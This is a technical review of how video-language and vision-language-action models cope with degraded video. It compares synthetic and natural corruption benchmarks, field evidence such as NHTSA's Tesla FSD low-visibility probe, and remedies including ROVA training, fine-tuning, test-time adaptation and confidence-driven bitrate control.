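MiniCPM-V 4.5, a model with 8 billion parameters, beat the same-sized version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 in all four synthetic driving conditions but did worse in all four natural ones. Among larger models, He and colleagues found the same reversal. Gemma 4-31B and InternVL3.5-38B both beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B on the synthetic clips but did worse on the natural ones.

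Their detailed results also allow the models to be compared on the clean versions of the synthetic clips. The table shows the range of each model's lead over the Cosmos-Reason2 model of similar size across the four conditions. The Qwen3-VL row and the clean column are calculated from the published scores and losses.

| Lead over Cosmos-Reason2 (points) | Clean clips | Same clips with artificial weather or darkness | Natural clips |
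|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (8B) | +1.1 to +3.2 | +0.5 to +3.7 | −4.3 to −12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +2.7 to +4.0 | +1.9 to +4.3 | −2.2 to −6.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | +2.3 to +3.9 | +3.4 to +7.0 | −5.2 to −7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +0.2 to +1.4 | +3.2 to +6.0 | −5.0 to −7.5 |

Unrealistic artificial weather can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four models were already clearly ahead of Cosmos-Reason2-32B on the clean clips. The fourth, InternVL3.5-38B, was almost level with it on those clips and took the lead because it lost less accuracy under artificial weather. That advantage did not carry over to natural footage.

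The two sets also differ in their scenes and questions. All the synthetic driving clips come from one collection of accident videos, while the natural clips come from several general driving datasets. A model trained on more footage like the natural clips would have an advantage on those clips regardless of the weather.

Frame size is another possible cause, because Cosmos-Reason2 could receive larger frames than MiniCPM-V 4.5 and InternVL3.5. But the order of Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B also reversed, even though they had the same frame rate and pixel budget.

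The 23 models tested on both the artificially degraded driving clips and the natural set still rank in a fairly similar order on each. The rank correlation between their accuracies on the two sets, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Much of this agreement comes from the models' wide range of ability, since a 27-billion-parameter model beats a 2-billion-parameter one on almost any test.

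Accuracy on the clean versions of the same clips predicts the natural ranking just as well, also with a correlation of about 0.87. Adding artificial weather made the questions harder but did not make the test predict that ranking any better.

The accuracy loss is a worse guide to performance on natural footage. InternVL3.5-38B and VITA-1.5 lost the least accuracy to artificial weather and darkness (5.7 and 6.7 points on average), yet they ranked tenth and twenty-first of the 23 models on natural footage. Someone choosing a model for a car would learn more from a few hundred questions about footage from that car's own camera than from a small difference in synthetic robustness scores. Synthetic corruptions are still useful for training and for measuring how one kind of damage affects a fixed set of clips.

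### Does artificial blur resemble real blur?

Evidence from still images is more favourable to artificial corruptions. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) took 4,913 sharp photographs from RealBlur, a dataset that also contains photographs with real blur, and added synthetic motion blur at the second of five severity levels. They then used Fréchet inception distance (FID) to compare the sharp, synthetically blurred and naturally blurred photographs.

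To calculate FID, an image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features. Each collection then has an average vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance between two collections is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Collections with identical averages and covariances have an FID of 0.

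| Collections compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and synthetic blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp and synthetic blur | 26.8 |

Synthetic blur was closer to real blur than the sharp photographs were, but Qiu and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they conclude that synthetic corruptions approximate real ones faithfully. The FID between synthetic and real blur is still more than two thirds of the FID between sharp photographs and real blur. They also don't report the FID between two separate samples of real blur, which would show how low the score can go with this many pictures. The check also covers only one strength of one corruption and includes no video.

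Even a very low FID would not show that models make the same errors on real and synthetic blur, because FID compares whole collections of pictures, not the two versions of each picture. Suppose a real hand movement smears the syrup label sideways, while the synthetic blur smears it vertically. If both collections contain smears in every direction, their averages and covariances can still match closely. But the two smears damage different strokes of the label's digits, so a model may misread one version and read the other correctly.

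FID also depends on features that help a network recognise objects, and these may hardly respond to a missing decimal point.

A direct test would ask the same questions about a sharp, a really blurred and a synthetically blurred version of each scene. If F_real and F_syn are the sets of degradation-sensitive questions for the two kinds of blur, their overlap is

|F_real ∩ F_syn| / |F_real ∪ F_syn|,

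the number of questions that fail under both kinds divided by the number that fail under at least one. Two kinds of blur could each cost a model 10 points and have an overlap of zero. Qiu and colleagues plan to add naturally degraded photographs to their test, with questions that GPT-4o drafts and people correct. That would show how accurate models are on real damage, though only matched versions of the same scenes would give the overlap.

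### A phone in an elevator

Wu and colleagues ran their elevator test on a real network. During the test, the uplink (the bandwidth from phone to server) fell from 5 to 1.23 megabits per second. They sent the data from an iPhone 17 at 2:45 in the morning, when few other people were using the network, and the connection sustained the full rate while the phone was still.

When they replayed this recording of the bandwidth on a prototype video assistant that used Gemini Live, frames arrived up to 1,389 milliseconds late because the encoder kept sending more data than the connection could carry. If the encoder sends at rate R, the connection carries only B and the encoder takes a time t to react, the backlog delays new frames by about

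(R − B) · t / B.

With the measured reaction time of about 1.17 seconds and a bandwidth of 1.23 megabits per second, a stream of only 2.7 megabits per second would build up a delay of 1.4 seconds. Wu and colleagues put the limit for fluent conversation at 300 milliseconds, including the model's response time, so this delay would be a problem even if the model answered correctly.

After the delay, the encoder cut its bitrate sharply, which blurred the video and led to the errors in the shelf example, first from Gemini Live and then from Gemini 3 Pro on the same frames. A bitrate of 968 kilobits per second had been enough for a correct answer, and the bandwidth in the elevator never fell that low. If both results come from the same run, the encoder must have cut its bitrate well below what the connection could carry. A test that sets the bitrate equal to the available bandwidth would miss this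 drop.

The measurement shows that an ordinary movement can cause both delay and wrong answers, but not how often this happens. Wu and colleagues present only one elevator recording and a few example answers from two Google models about a single scene. For a larger evaluation, they replayed recordings from people walking and driving but selected the segments with large fluctuations, so these also represent difficult moments rather than typical use.

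An estimate of the error rate in everyday use would need

P(wrong) = Σ_b P(b) · P(wrong | b),

where P(b) is the share of users' questions that arrive when the video has bitrate b. DeViBench offers figures for the second factor, for its own kind of question. The first factor requires bitrate logs from ordinary use over days or weeks.

### Which errors matter most?

Average accuracy gives every question equal weight, but questions are rarely equally important in deployment. For one rainy clip in GRAPE-Bench, a level 1 question asks whether the car stopped for a red light, and a level 3 question asks how many vehicles were initially queuing on the left. The second question is much harder, and 90% of the models got it wrong, but the first matters more to a driver.

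To see whether this pattern is general, He and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate the safety relevance of all 1,716 natural questions from 0 to 100. The average rating was 73.0 at level 1, 64.9 at level 2 and 51.5 at level 3. For 408 of the 572 clips, the level 1 question got a higher rating than the level 3 question.

GPT-6 Sol gave higher ratings overall (85.5, 80.1 and 63.4) but ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The ratings therefore don't depend on one model's quirks, but they could still be wrong, because both raters are language models that used the same instructions and saw only the questions and options, not the videos. For example, "Is there a pedestrian?" gets the same rating whether the pedestrian is stepping into the road or standing behind a fence. Ratings from road-safety experts who had watched the clips would be much stronger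 evidence.

The choice of weights can change which model scores best. Kimi K3 beats Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 2.2 points overall but trails it at level 1, 86.7% to 89.5%. If each level is weighted by its average rating, Kimi K3 still leads by 1.9 points. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leads only if a level 1 question counts more than about 3.4 times as much as a question at either of the other levels.

Such a weight is not extreme, since missing a red light could do hundreds of times as much harm as miscounting a queue. However, the difference at level 1 is only about 16 questions, which is too few to be confident that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is better at basic judgments.

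GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, answered 90.2% of the 572 level 1 questions correctly. The score does not distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false alarm, though the two would have different consequences on the road. It also does not show whether the errors occur at moments when a driver has to act.

### When answers become actions

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what its camera sees next. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, on 40 simulated tasks. The models completed 79% to 97% of the tasks with clean inputs, but 40% to 63% when averaged over 22 kinds of disturbance, including blur, compression, misleading instructions and delayed commands.

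Under motion blur, the robots kept on average 46% of their clean success rate. The video LLMs in GRAPE-Bench kept 91% of their clean accuracy. The two tests use different models, tasks and strengths of blur, so the gap is only suggestive, but a sequence of decisions would produce one like it. If a robot has to make n correct decisions and each is right with probability p, it succeeds with probability

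pⁿ.

Each attempt in *LIBERO-MOR* allows up to 22 decisions. If a robot must get all 22 right, it completes 80% of its tasks when each decision has a 99% chance of being correct, but only 41% when that chance is 96%. A 3-point drop in accuracy per decision, which would look minor in a question-answering test, roughly halves the number of completed tasks. Real robots can sometimes correct a mistake, so the actual decline is less steep than this calculation suggests.

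Blur also affected the models very differently, which the average does not show. The table gives the share of their success on clean input that three models kept at each strength of motion blur.

| Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |
| π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |

A test with only mild blur would rate TBD-VLA and π0.5 as equally robust, but strong blur leaves π0.5 almost unable to complete any task. Success rates on clean inputs would not reveal this difference either, because π0.5 had the highest of the seven models (97%).

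Changes to the text can also cause unexpected failures. When Chen and colleagues added distracting content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost every task even at the mildest setting, while the other five models kept roughly 60% to 73% of their success rate on unaltered inputs. All these results come from simulation, so they show how errors can build up but not how often real robots fail.

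### Failures in the field

No source covered here shows that poor video caused a deployed video-language model to fail. Such failures may be rare, or they may leave no public record, since an operator who gets a wrong answer has little reason to save the video and work out why. For surveillance and for robots outside the laboratory, the sources contain no field evidence of success or failure.

The closest case from driving involves a different kind of system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating it. CarComplaints, in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, quotes the regulator's description of FSD as a driver-assistance system that relies exclusively on cameras. The regulator's published description does not identify FSD as a video-language model.

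NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis focuses on whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver early enough.

Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the regulator knows of nine incidents that may be related, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and is examining six more. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility, and concluded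 from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

These findings point to poor camera visibility as a cause more directly than any evidence available for video-language models, but they don't settle the cause. The investigation was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data have led to under-reporting, in which case the count of nine would be too low.

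For assistive technology, the nearest evidence comes from photos rather than video. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) studies how image quality affects the captions vision-language models write for photos of household products. Its example photos, taken by blind and low-vision people, include a blurred can of soup and a blurred, rotated package of skin cream. Sighted people can recognise the products, but blur, poor framing and rotation make them difficult for the models. Several of the photos have two or three of these problems at once, whereas most robustness tests apply one corruption at a time to a well-framed picture.

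## What makes models more robust to poor video?

Training on artificially corrupted video has produced large gains, but mainly on the kinds of corruption used in training. Developers can also adapt a model while it is in use, or change how a phone sends the video. The table lists four remedies and the kinds of poor video researchers tested them on.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Blur | Low bitrate | Low resolution |
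|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROVA | Training | Camera movement, but not defocus | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on GRAPE-Bench | Training | In the training data, but the main test was bad weather and darkness | As for blur | No |
| HAT-VTR | While the model is in use | Motion blur and defocus | Yes | No |
| Artic | Transmission | No | Yes | Not separately |

### Rewarding the clean-video answer

He, Boo and Yoon (2026), in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, present ROVA, a method that trains video LLMs to give the same answer whether a video is clean or corrupted. It has three steps:

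1. A program makes a corrupted copy of each training video. It adds bad weather, a change of lighting, camera movement or an obstruction, keeps the effect consistent from frame to frame, and shuffles the frames.
2. The model tries the question on both versions. If it answers correctly and consistently with a confidence above 0.8, training skips the example. If its answers are wrong or very different, the program stores the example and tries it again later, up to three times. Training uses the remaining, moderately hard examples at once.
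3. The model writes several answers for each version, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score is

R = F + A + 0.3 · S_reasoning + 0.7 · S_answer.

F is 1 if the reply has the required format, and A is 1 if the answer is correct. S_answer is 1 if the answers from the two versions match. S_reasoning is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how closely the reasoning matches. GPT-4o judges both kinds of agreement.

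Agreement is a good target only if the clean-video answer is right. Suppose the model misreads the clean syrup label as 25 ml. Repeating this answer and its reasoning for the corrupted copy scores 1 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2. The correct answer, 2.5 ml, also scores 1 + 1 = 2 if its reasoning contradicts the clean version, so the reward does not favour the correct answer. This calculation assumes that A refers to the corrupted-video answer, but the pseudocode computes A from the clean-video answer, which would reward correcting the mistake even less.

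Agreement may also be a poor target when the corrupted copy no longer shows the answer. If the label is illegible, the reward encourages the model to name a dose anyway, whereas training to refuse would reward it for declining to answer. Step 2 should remove many of these cases because it uses a prompt to check whether the corrupted video alone contains enough information. Shuffled frames pose the same problem for questions about the order of events.

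Training with stronger corruption did not help. In a test after the first pass through the training data, accuracy was 40.2% at a corruption strength of 0.5, 39.1% at 0.7 and 36.8% at 0.9.

### Results on PVRBench

He, Boo and Yoon also built PVRBench, which applies 12 styles of corruption:

- **Lighting:** dusk, night, overexposure and shadow
- **Camera movement:** translation, zoom and rotation
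- **Obstructions:** static and moving
- **Weather:** fog, rain and snow

The source videos are 1,547 clips of drones flying through real and simulated cities and 288 clips of indoor scenes. Typical questions are about routes, distances and directions. The stated total of more than 9,000 videos and 51,000 questions probably includes about five versions of each clip.

The table shows accuracy before and after ROVA training. Embodied-R is a model that its developers had already trained to reason about space.

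| Model | Clean video | Corrupted video | Gain on corrupted video (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% → 53% | 33% → 47% | 14 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% → 59% | 45% → 56% | 11 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-13B | 53% → 56% | 40% → 52% | 12 | 30% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 46% → 47% | 31% → 40% | 9 | 29% |
| Embodied-R-7B | 54% → 55% | 42% → 50% | 8 | 19% |

The paper's abstract claims a relative gain of at least 24%, but Embodied-R's result does not fit this claim. Relative gains also look large when the starting score is low. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 33% and gained 14 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 42%.

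ROVA made the models more robust in the strict sense, because it raised accuracy much more on corrupted video than on clean video. With ROVA, corruption lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 6 points instead of 18. Robust-TO's lead, however, came mostly from better answers on clean video.

But the corruptions in training and testing came from the same four groups. He, Boo and Yoon therefore trained Qwen3-VL-13B with only two groups, weather and obstructions, and tested it on the other two to see whether the training transfers to them.

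| Qwen3-VL-13B | Changed lighting | Camera movement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43% | 39% |
| Trained with random masks of a fixed shape | 47.1% | 45.4% |
| Trained with weather and obstructions | 53.6% | 52.9% |

The skill transferred to unfamiliar corruptions. Training with random masks also produced about two fifths of the gain, so the model probably learned, in part, to cope with missing pieces of the picture. PVRBench does not include defocus or compression, which instead remove fine detail across the whole picture.

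GPT-4o also rated the models' reasoning on corrupted video from 0 to 5, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rose from 2.55 to 2.99. GPT-4o had supplied the training reward too, but learning its preferences seems unlikely to explain much of the rise, because training with an open model as the judge gave almost the same rating (2.97) and accuracy (46.7%, compared with 47.0%).

ROVA training took 134 GPU-hours on four A100 processors, nearly twice the 72 hours of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model has to answer from two versions of each video. Running the trained model takes no more compute than before.

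### Fine-tuning on synthetic corruptions

PVRBench contains only artificial corruptions. He et al., who built GRAPE-Bench, tested whether training on artificial corruptions improves answers about natural footage. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on up to 30,924 questions from their synthetic set and tested it on their natural driving clips. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

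Researchers compared three kinds of training. The simplest teaches the model to output the letter of the correct option. The second teaches it to write out its reasoning before the answer. The third trains the reasoning model further, using a frozen copy of it as a "teacher" that sees the clean video and the correct answer.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog | All natural clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
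| Before training | 73.7% | 74.9% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 76.7% |
| Answer letter only | 79.2% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 81.1% |
| Reasoning and answer | 74.6% | 74.6% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, then teacher | 77.2% | 78.9% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 80.4% |

The simplest training worked at least as well as the others, with a gain of 4.4 percentage points, or about 75 more correct answers. He and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped less because the answer makes up only a small part of a long training text.

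In training with the teacher, the student writes a response to the corrupted video. For each token of this response, the teacher and the student each give probabilities for what should come next. Training minimises

L = average over tokens of KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher) + 0.5 · L_answer,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities and L_answer is the error on the final answer. For example, after "The label says", the student might divide its probability between "2.5 ml" and "25 ml", while the teacher favours "2.5 ml". Training then moves the student towards "2.5 ml". The teacher raised accuracy by 2.3 points over reasoning alone, but it saw the correct answer as well as the clean video, so the gain can't be attributed to the clean video alone.

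Too high a learning rate can undo the benefit of training on synthetic video. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each step, and the table shows three training runs with different rates.

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Synthetic validation questions | Natural clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 87.3% | 81.8% |

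Two passes at the high learning rate made the model worse on natural footage than it had been before training (76.7%). The synthetic score did not show this decline, because it was almost identical for the runs that reached 75.0% and 81.8% on natural footage. A developer would therefore need some natural footage to decide when to stop training.

He and colleagues also tried a smaller change that shifts accuracy between easy and hard questions. They left the model's weights unchanged and added a vector to its internal features h:

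h ← h + u + λd,

where u and d are learned vectors and λ is a setting between −1 and 1. On natural clips that they kept out of training, moving λ from −1 to 1 raised accuracy on level 1 questions from 79.7% to 82.4% and lowered it on level 3 questions from 73.4% to 72.2%. Overall accuracy stayed between 76.7% and 77.8%. This could suit a driving system, but it adds little robustness.

### Robustness or practice with the questions?

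Fine-tuning may have taught Qwen3.5-9B to handle poor video, or it may have given it practice with this style of question. A control could separate the two. Let N be the accuracy on natural clips after the same training with the clean versions of the videos. Then

81.1 − 76.7 = (N − 76.7) + (81.1 − N).

The first bracket is the gain from training on the questions and videos, and the second is the gain from corrupting the videos. If N were 80%, for example, corruption would account for only 1.1 of the 4.4 points. The main results compare the trained model only with the original one, so they do not give N. They also do not show how training affected accuracy on clean video. The control would be easy to run with GRAPE-Bench's clean videos.

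Some of the gain probably came from practice. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 74.6% on GRAPE-Bench's corrupted videos and 84.0% on the clean versions. After training, it scored 86% to 87% on the synthetic validation questions. If these questions are about as hard as the rest and use corrupted videos, training more than made up for the loss from corruption, which better robustness alone could not do.

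The speed of the improvement also fits this explanation. Accuracy on level 2 questions rose from 78.3% to about 82% within the first 3,000 training questions and then hardly changed. Accuracy on level 3 questions rose more slowly, from 69.9% to 75.4% over the full training set, so the model may have learned something beyond the question style.

ROVA comes closer to having the missing control, because He, Boo and Yoon also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the corrupted copies. In their efficiency table, accuracy starts at 43% and rises to 45% with ordinary training or 53% with ROVA, but the accompanying text gives 47% for ROVA, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The small rise in clean-video accuracy is better evidence that ROVA did more than provide practice, because practice should help with clean video too.

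### Adapting a retrieval model while it is in use

Training on corruptions works best when developers know what kind of damage to expect. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Zhang and colleagues developed HAT-VTR, a test-time adaptation method for retrieval models. It reduces the influence of "hubs", which are items that too many corrupted queries return.

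The MLVP benchmark applies twelve perturbations to videos from five collections. Six change the pixels (two kinds of noise, fog, snow, elastic distortion and H.264 compression). Three affect movement or objects (motion blur, defocus and covering the main object). The other three change the artistic style, insert part of a similar video or scramble the order of segments.

HAT-VTR keeps a record of recent similarity scores and uses it to correct new ones. Let S be a table with a row for each recent query and a column for each item in the collection. The corrected scores are

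Ŝ = m(S ⊙ W_item) + (1 − m)(S ⊙ W_query),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and m balances the two terms. W_item is high when an item fits this query much better than it fits other recent queries. W_query is high when the item fits this query better than other items do. Both come from a softmax, which turns a set of scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a blurred clip of the syrup bottle is the query, and the system has to choose between two texts. The vague text has a similarity of 0.60 with this clip and with two other recent clips. The correct text has a similarity of 0.55 with the syrup clip but only 0.20 with the others. With m = 0.5 and scores multiplied by 10 before each softmax, the result is:

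| Text | Original score | Score × W_item | Score × W_query | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A person in a room" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| "A person shows a syrup bottle" | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The correct text moves ahead because the vague one fits every clip equally well.

HAT-VTR also updates the encoder that processes the queries. Many adaptation methods do this by making the model more certain of its current best matches, but if those matches are hubs, this reinforces the errors. HAT-VTR therefore uses the corrected scores to choose which matches to learn from. Another part of the training keeps the vectors of different videos apart by minimising

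L = (1/B) Σᵢ exp(−‖zᵢ − z̄‖ / t),

where zᵢ is the vector of one of the B videos in a batch, z̄ is their average and t is a constant. The loss is large when all the vectors lie close to the average, which would make the videos hard to tell apart. A similar term keeps the frames within each video distinct.

Zhang and colleagues report that HAT-VTR consistently outperformed earlier adaptation methods, both when only the queries differed from the training data and when the collection differed too. Under added noise, it also restored a more balanced spread of results. Clean queries should benefit less, because they produced far fewer problems with hubs, which are items returned for too many queries.

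The system needs extra computation every time it is used, because it has to store recent scores and update the encoder as queries arrive. The correction could also penalise an item that is popular for good reason. If many people film the same product and look for its description, the correct description will match many recent queries and resemble a hub.

HAT-VTR is also less suited to searches where the poor video is in the collection. If someone types "person showing a syrup bottle", the query is clear, but the blurred clip's vector was computed in advance. Updating the query encoder does not change that vector, so only the score correction and a better match on the text side can help.

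### Setting the bitrate by the model's confidence

Wu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and improve the video that reaches it. Their system, Artic, has the model on the server rate from 0 to 1 whether the current video is good enough to answer from. The phone then uses this confidence to set the next bitrate. If R is the current bitrate, B the estimated available bandwidth, C the confidence and τ the target confidence, the rule is

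δ = (τ − C) / τ,

w = δ · |δ|,

R_next = min(B, R + w · (B − R)).

Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.8. With a current bitrate of 1,000 kbps and 3,000 kbps available:

- At a confidence of 0.4, δ is 0.5 and w is 0.25, so the bitrate rises to 1,000 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 1,500 kbps.
- At a confidence of 0.9, δ is −0.125 and w is about −0.016, so the bitrate falls to about 969 kbps.
- If the available bandwidth drops to 600 kbps, the bitrate falls to 600 kbps at any confidence.

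Ordinary video calls raise the bitrate whenever the connection allows, since people prefer a sharper picture. Artic stops raising it once the model is confident and leaves the rest of the bandwidth free. In the elevator recording, 1,230 kbps remained after the bandwidth dropped, so a 969 kbps stream would have fit without building up a delay.

The rule raises the bitrate much faster than it lowers it. In this example, a confidence of 0 raises the next bitrate to the full available bandwidth, while a confidence of 1 lowers it only from 1,000 to 875 kbps. The formula has no lower limit. With a current bitrate of 200 kbps, 5,000 kbps available and a confidence of 1, it gives −100 kbps, so a working system needs a minimum.

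In a simulation where the bandwidth changed four times a minute, the rule cut the average delay by 148 milliseconds and raised the share of frames that arrived within 200 milliseconds from 65.5% to 82.5%. With one change a minute, it cut the average delay by only 24 milliseconds.

Artic relies on the model's confidence score to set the bitrate. Wu and colleagues found that the score generally matched accuracy in their test, but other studies found that confidence often stays high when the input is poor. If the model misreads the label as "25 ml" with a confidence of 0.9, Artic lowers the bitrate and makes the label even harder to read.

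Raising the bitrate also does not help if the camera is out of focus. If defocus keeps the confidence at 0.4, each update closes a quarter of the gap between the current bitrate and the available bandwidth. After five updates, the bitrate has climbed from 1,000 to about 2,500 kbps, which uses most of the spare bandwidth and leaves the picture blurred.

### More bits for the relevant region

When the connection is too slow for a higher bitrate and the model's confidence is still low, Artic concentrates the available bits on the part of the picture that matters for the conversation, while CoTAM does not use the user's question.

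The model on the server marks the relevant regions with boxes and sends their positions to the phone. Wu and colleagues measured a delay in a commercial assistant of 1.20 to 1.52 seconds between capturing a frame and receiving such boxes. The model therefore also predicts where the regions will be over the next 1.5 seconds.

The phone divides each frame into patches of, for example, 64 × 64 pixels and gives each patch an importance ρ and a quantization parameter:

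ρ = max(0, 1 − d / (0.5 · D)),

QP = 20 + 31 · (1 − ρ)²,

where d is the distance from the patch to the nearest box and D is the diagonal of the frame. In a 1280 × 720 picture, a patch inside the box around the syrup label gets a QP of 20. A patch 367 pixels away gets about 28, and one more than 734 pixels away gets 51, the coarsest setting.

At 290 kbps, region coding raised accuracy on DeViBench from 39% to 60%, but it makes the rest of the picture worse. If a user asks about a bottle and then about a box on the shelf behind it, the earlier frames may show the box only as a smear. Artic therefore normally keeps region coding off.

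DeViBench suits this method because most of its questions are about text in one part of a single frame. Region coding would probably help less with "How many people are in the room?", which requires the whole picture. It also works only if the model can identify the relevant region before the phone encodes the frame. If a user shows the label, puts the bottle away and then asks for the dose, the phone has already encoded the frames that show the label.

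Wu and colleagues compared the complete system, Artic, with ordinary video-call software on recordings of strongly fluctuating mobile connections. They estimated the available bandwidth with two common methods, GCC and BBR.

| Bandwidth estimate | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in average delay | Bandwidth saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | +15.1 | about −88 ms | 47% |
| BBR | +5.2 (79.6% → 84.8%) | −135 ms | 70% |

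The paper's two headline results come from different tests. Accuracy rose by 15.12% in the GCC test, and delay fell by 135.31 milliseconds in the BBR test.

With GCC, the bitrate rule alone lowered accuracy by 4.3 points because it sent less detail, but region coding more than made up for the loss. Artic cut the average delay from 568 to about 480 milliseconds, so most of the delay on a bad connection remained. Wu and colleagues estimate that a fluent conversation allows 300 milliseconds in total, of which the model needs at least 232, leaving at most 68 for sending the video.

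All accuracy results come from one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, and from questions that Wu and colleagues selected because they were sensitive to bitrate. The encoder's resolution and frame rate also followed industry settings, so some low-bitrate results may also reflect lower resolution. The extra feedback raised the assistant's estimated cost from 31 to 40 cents a minute, mostly because the model has to locate the relevant regions.
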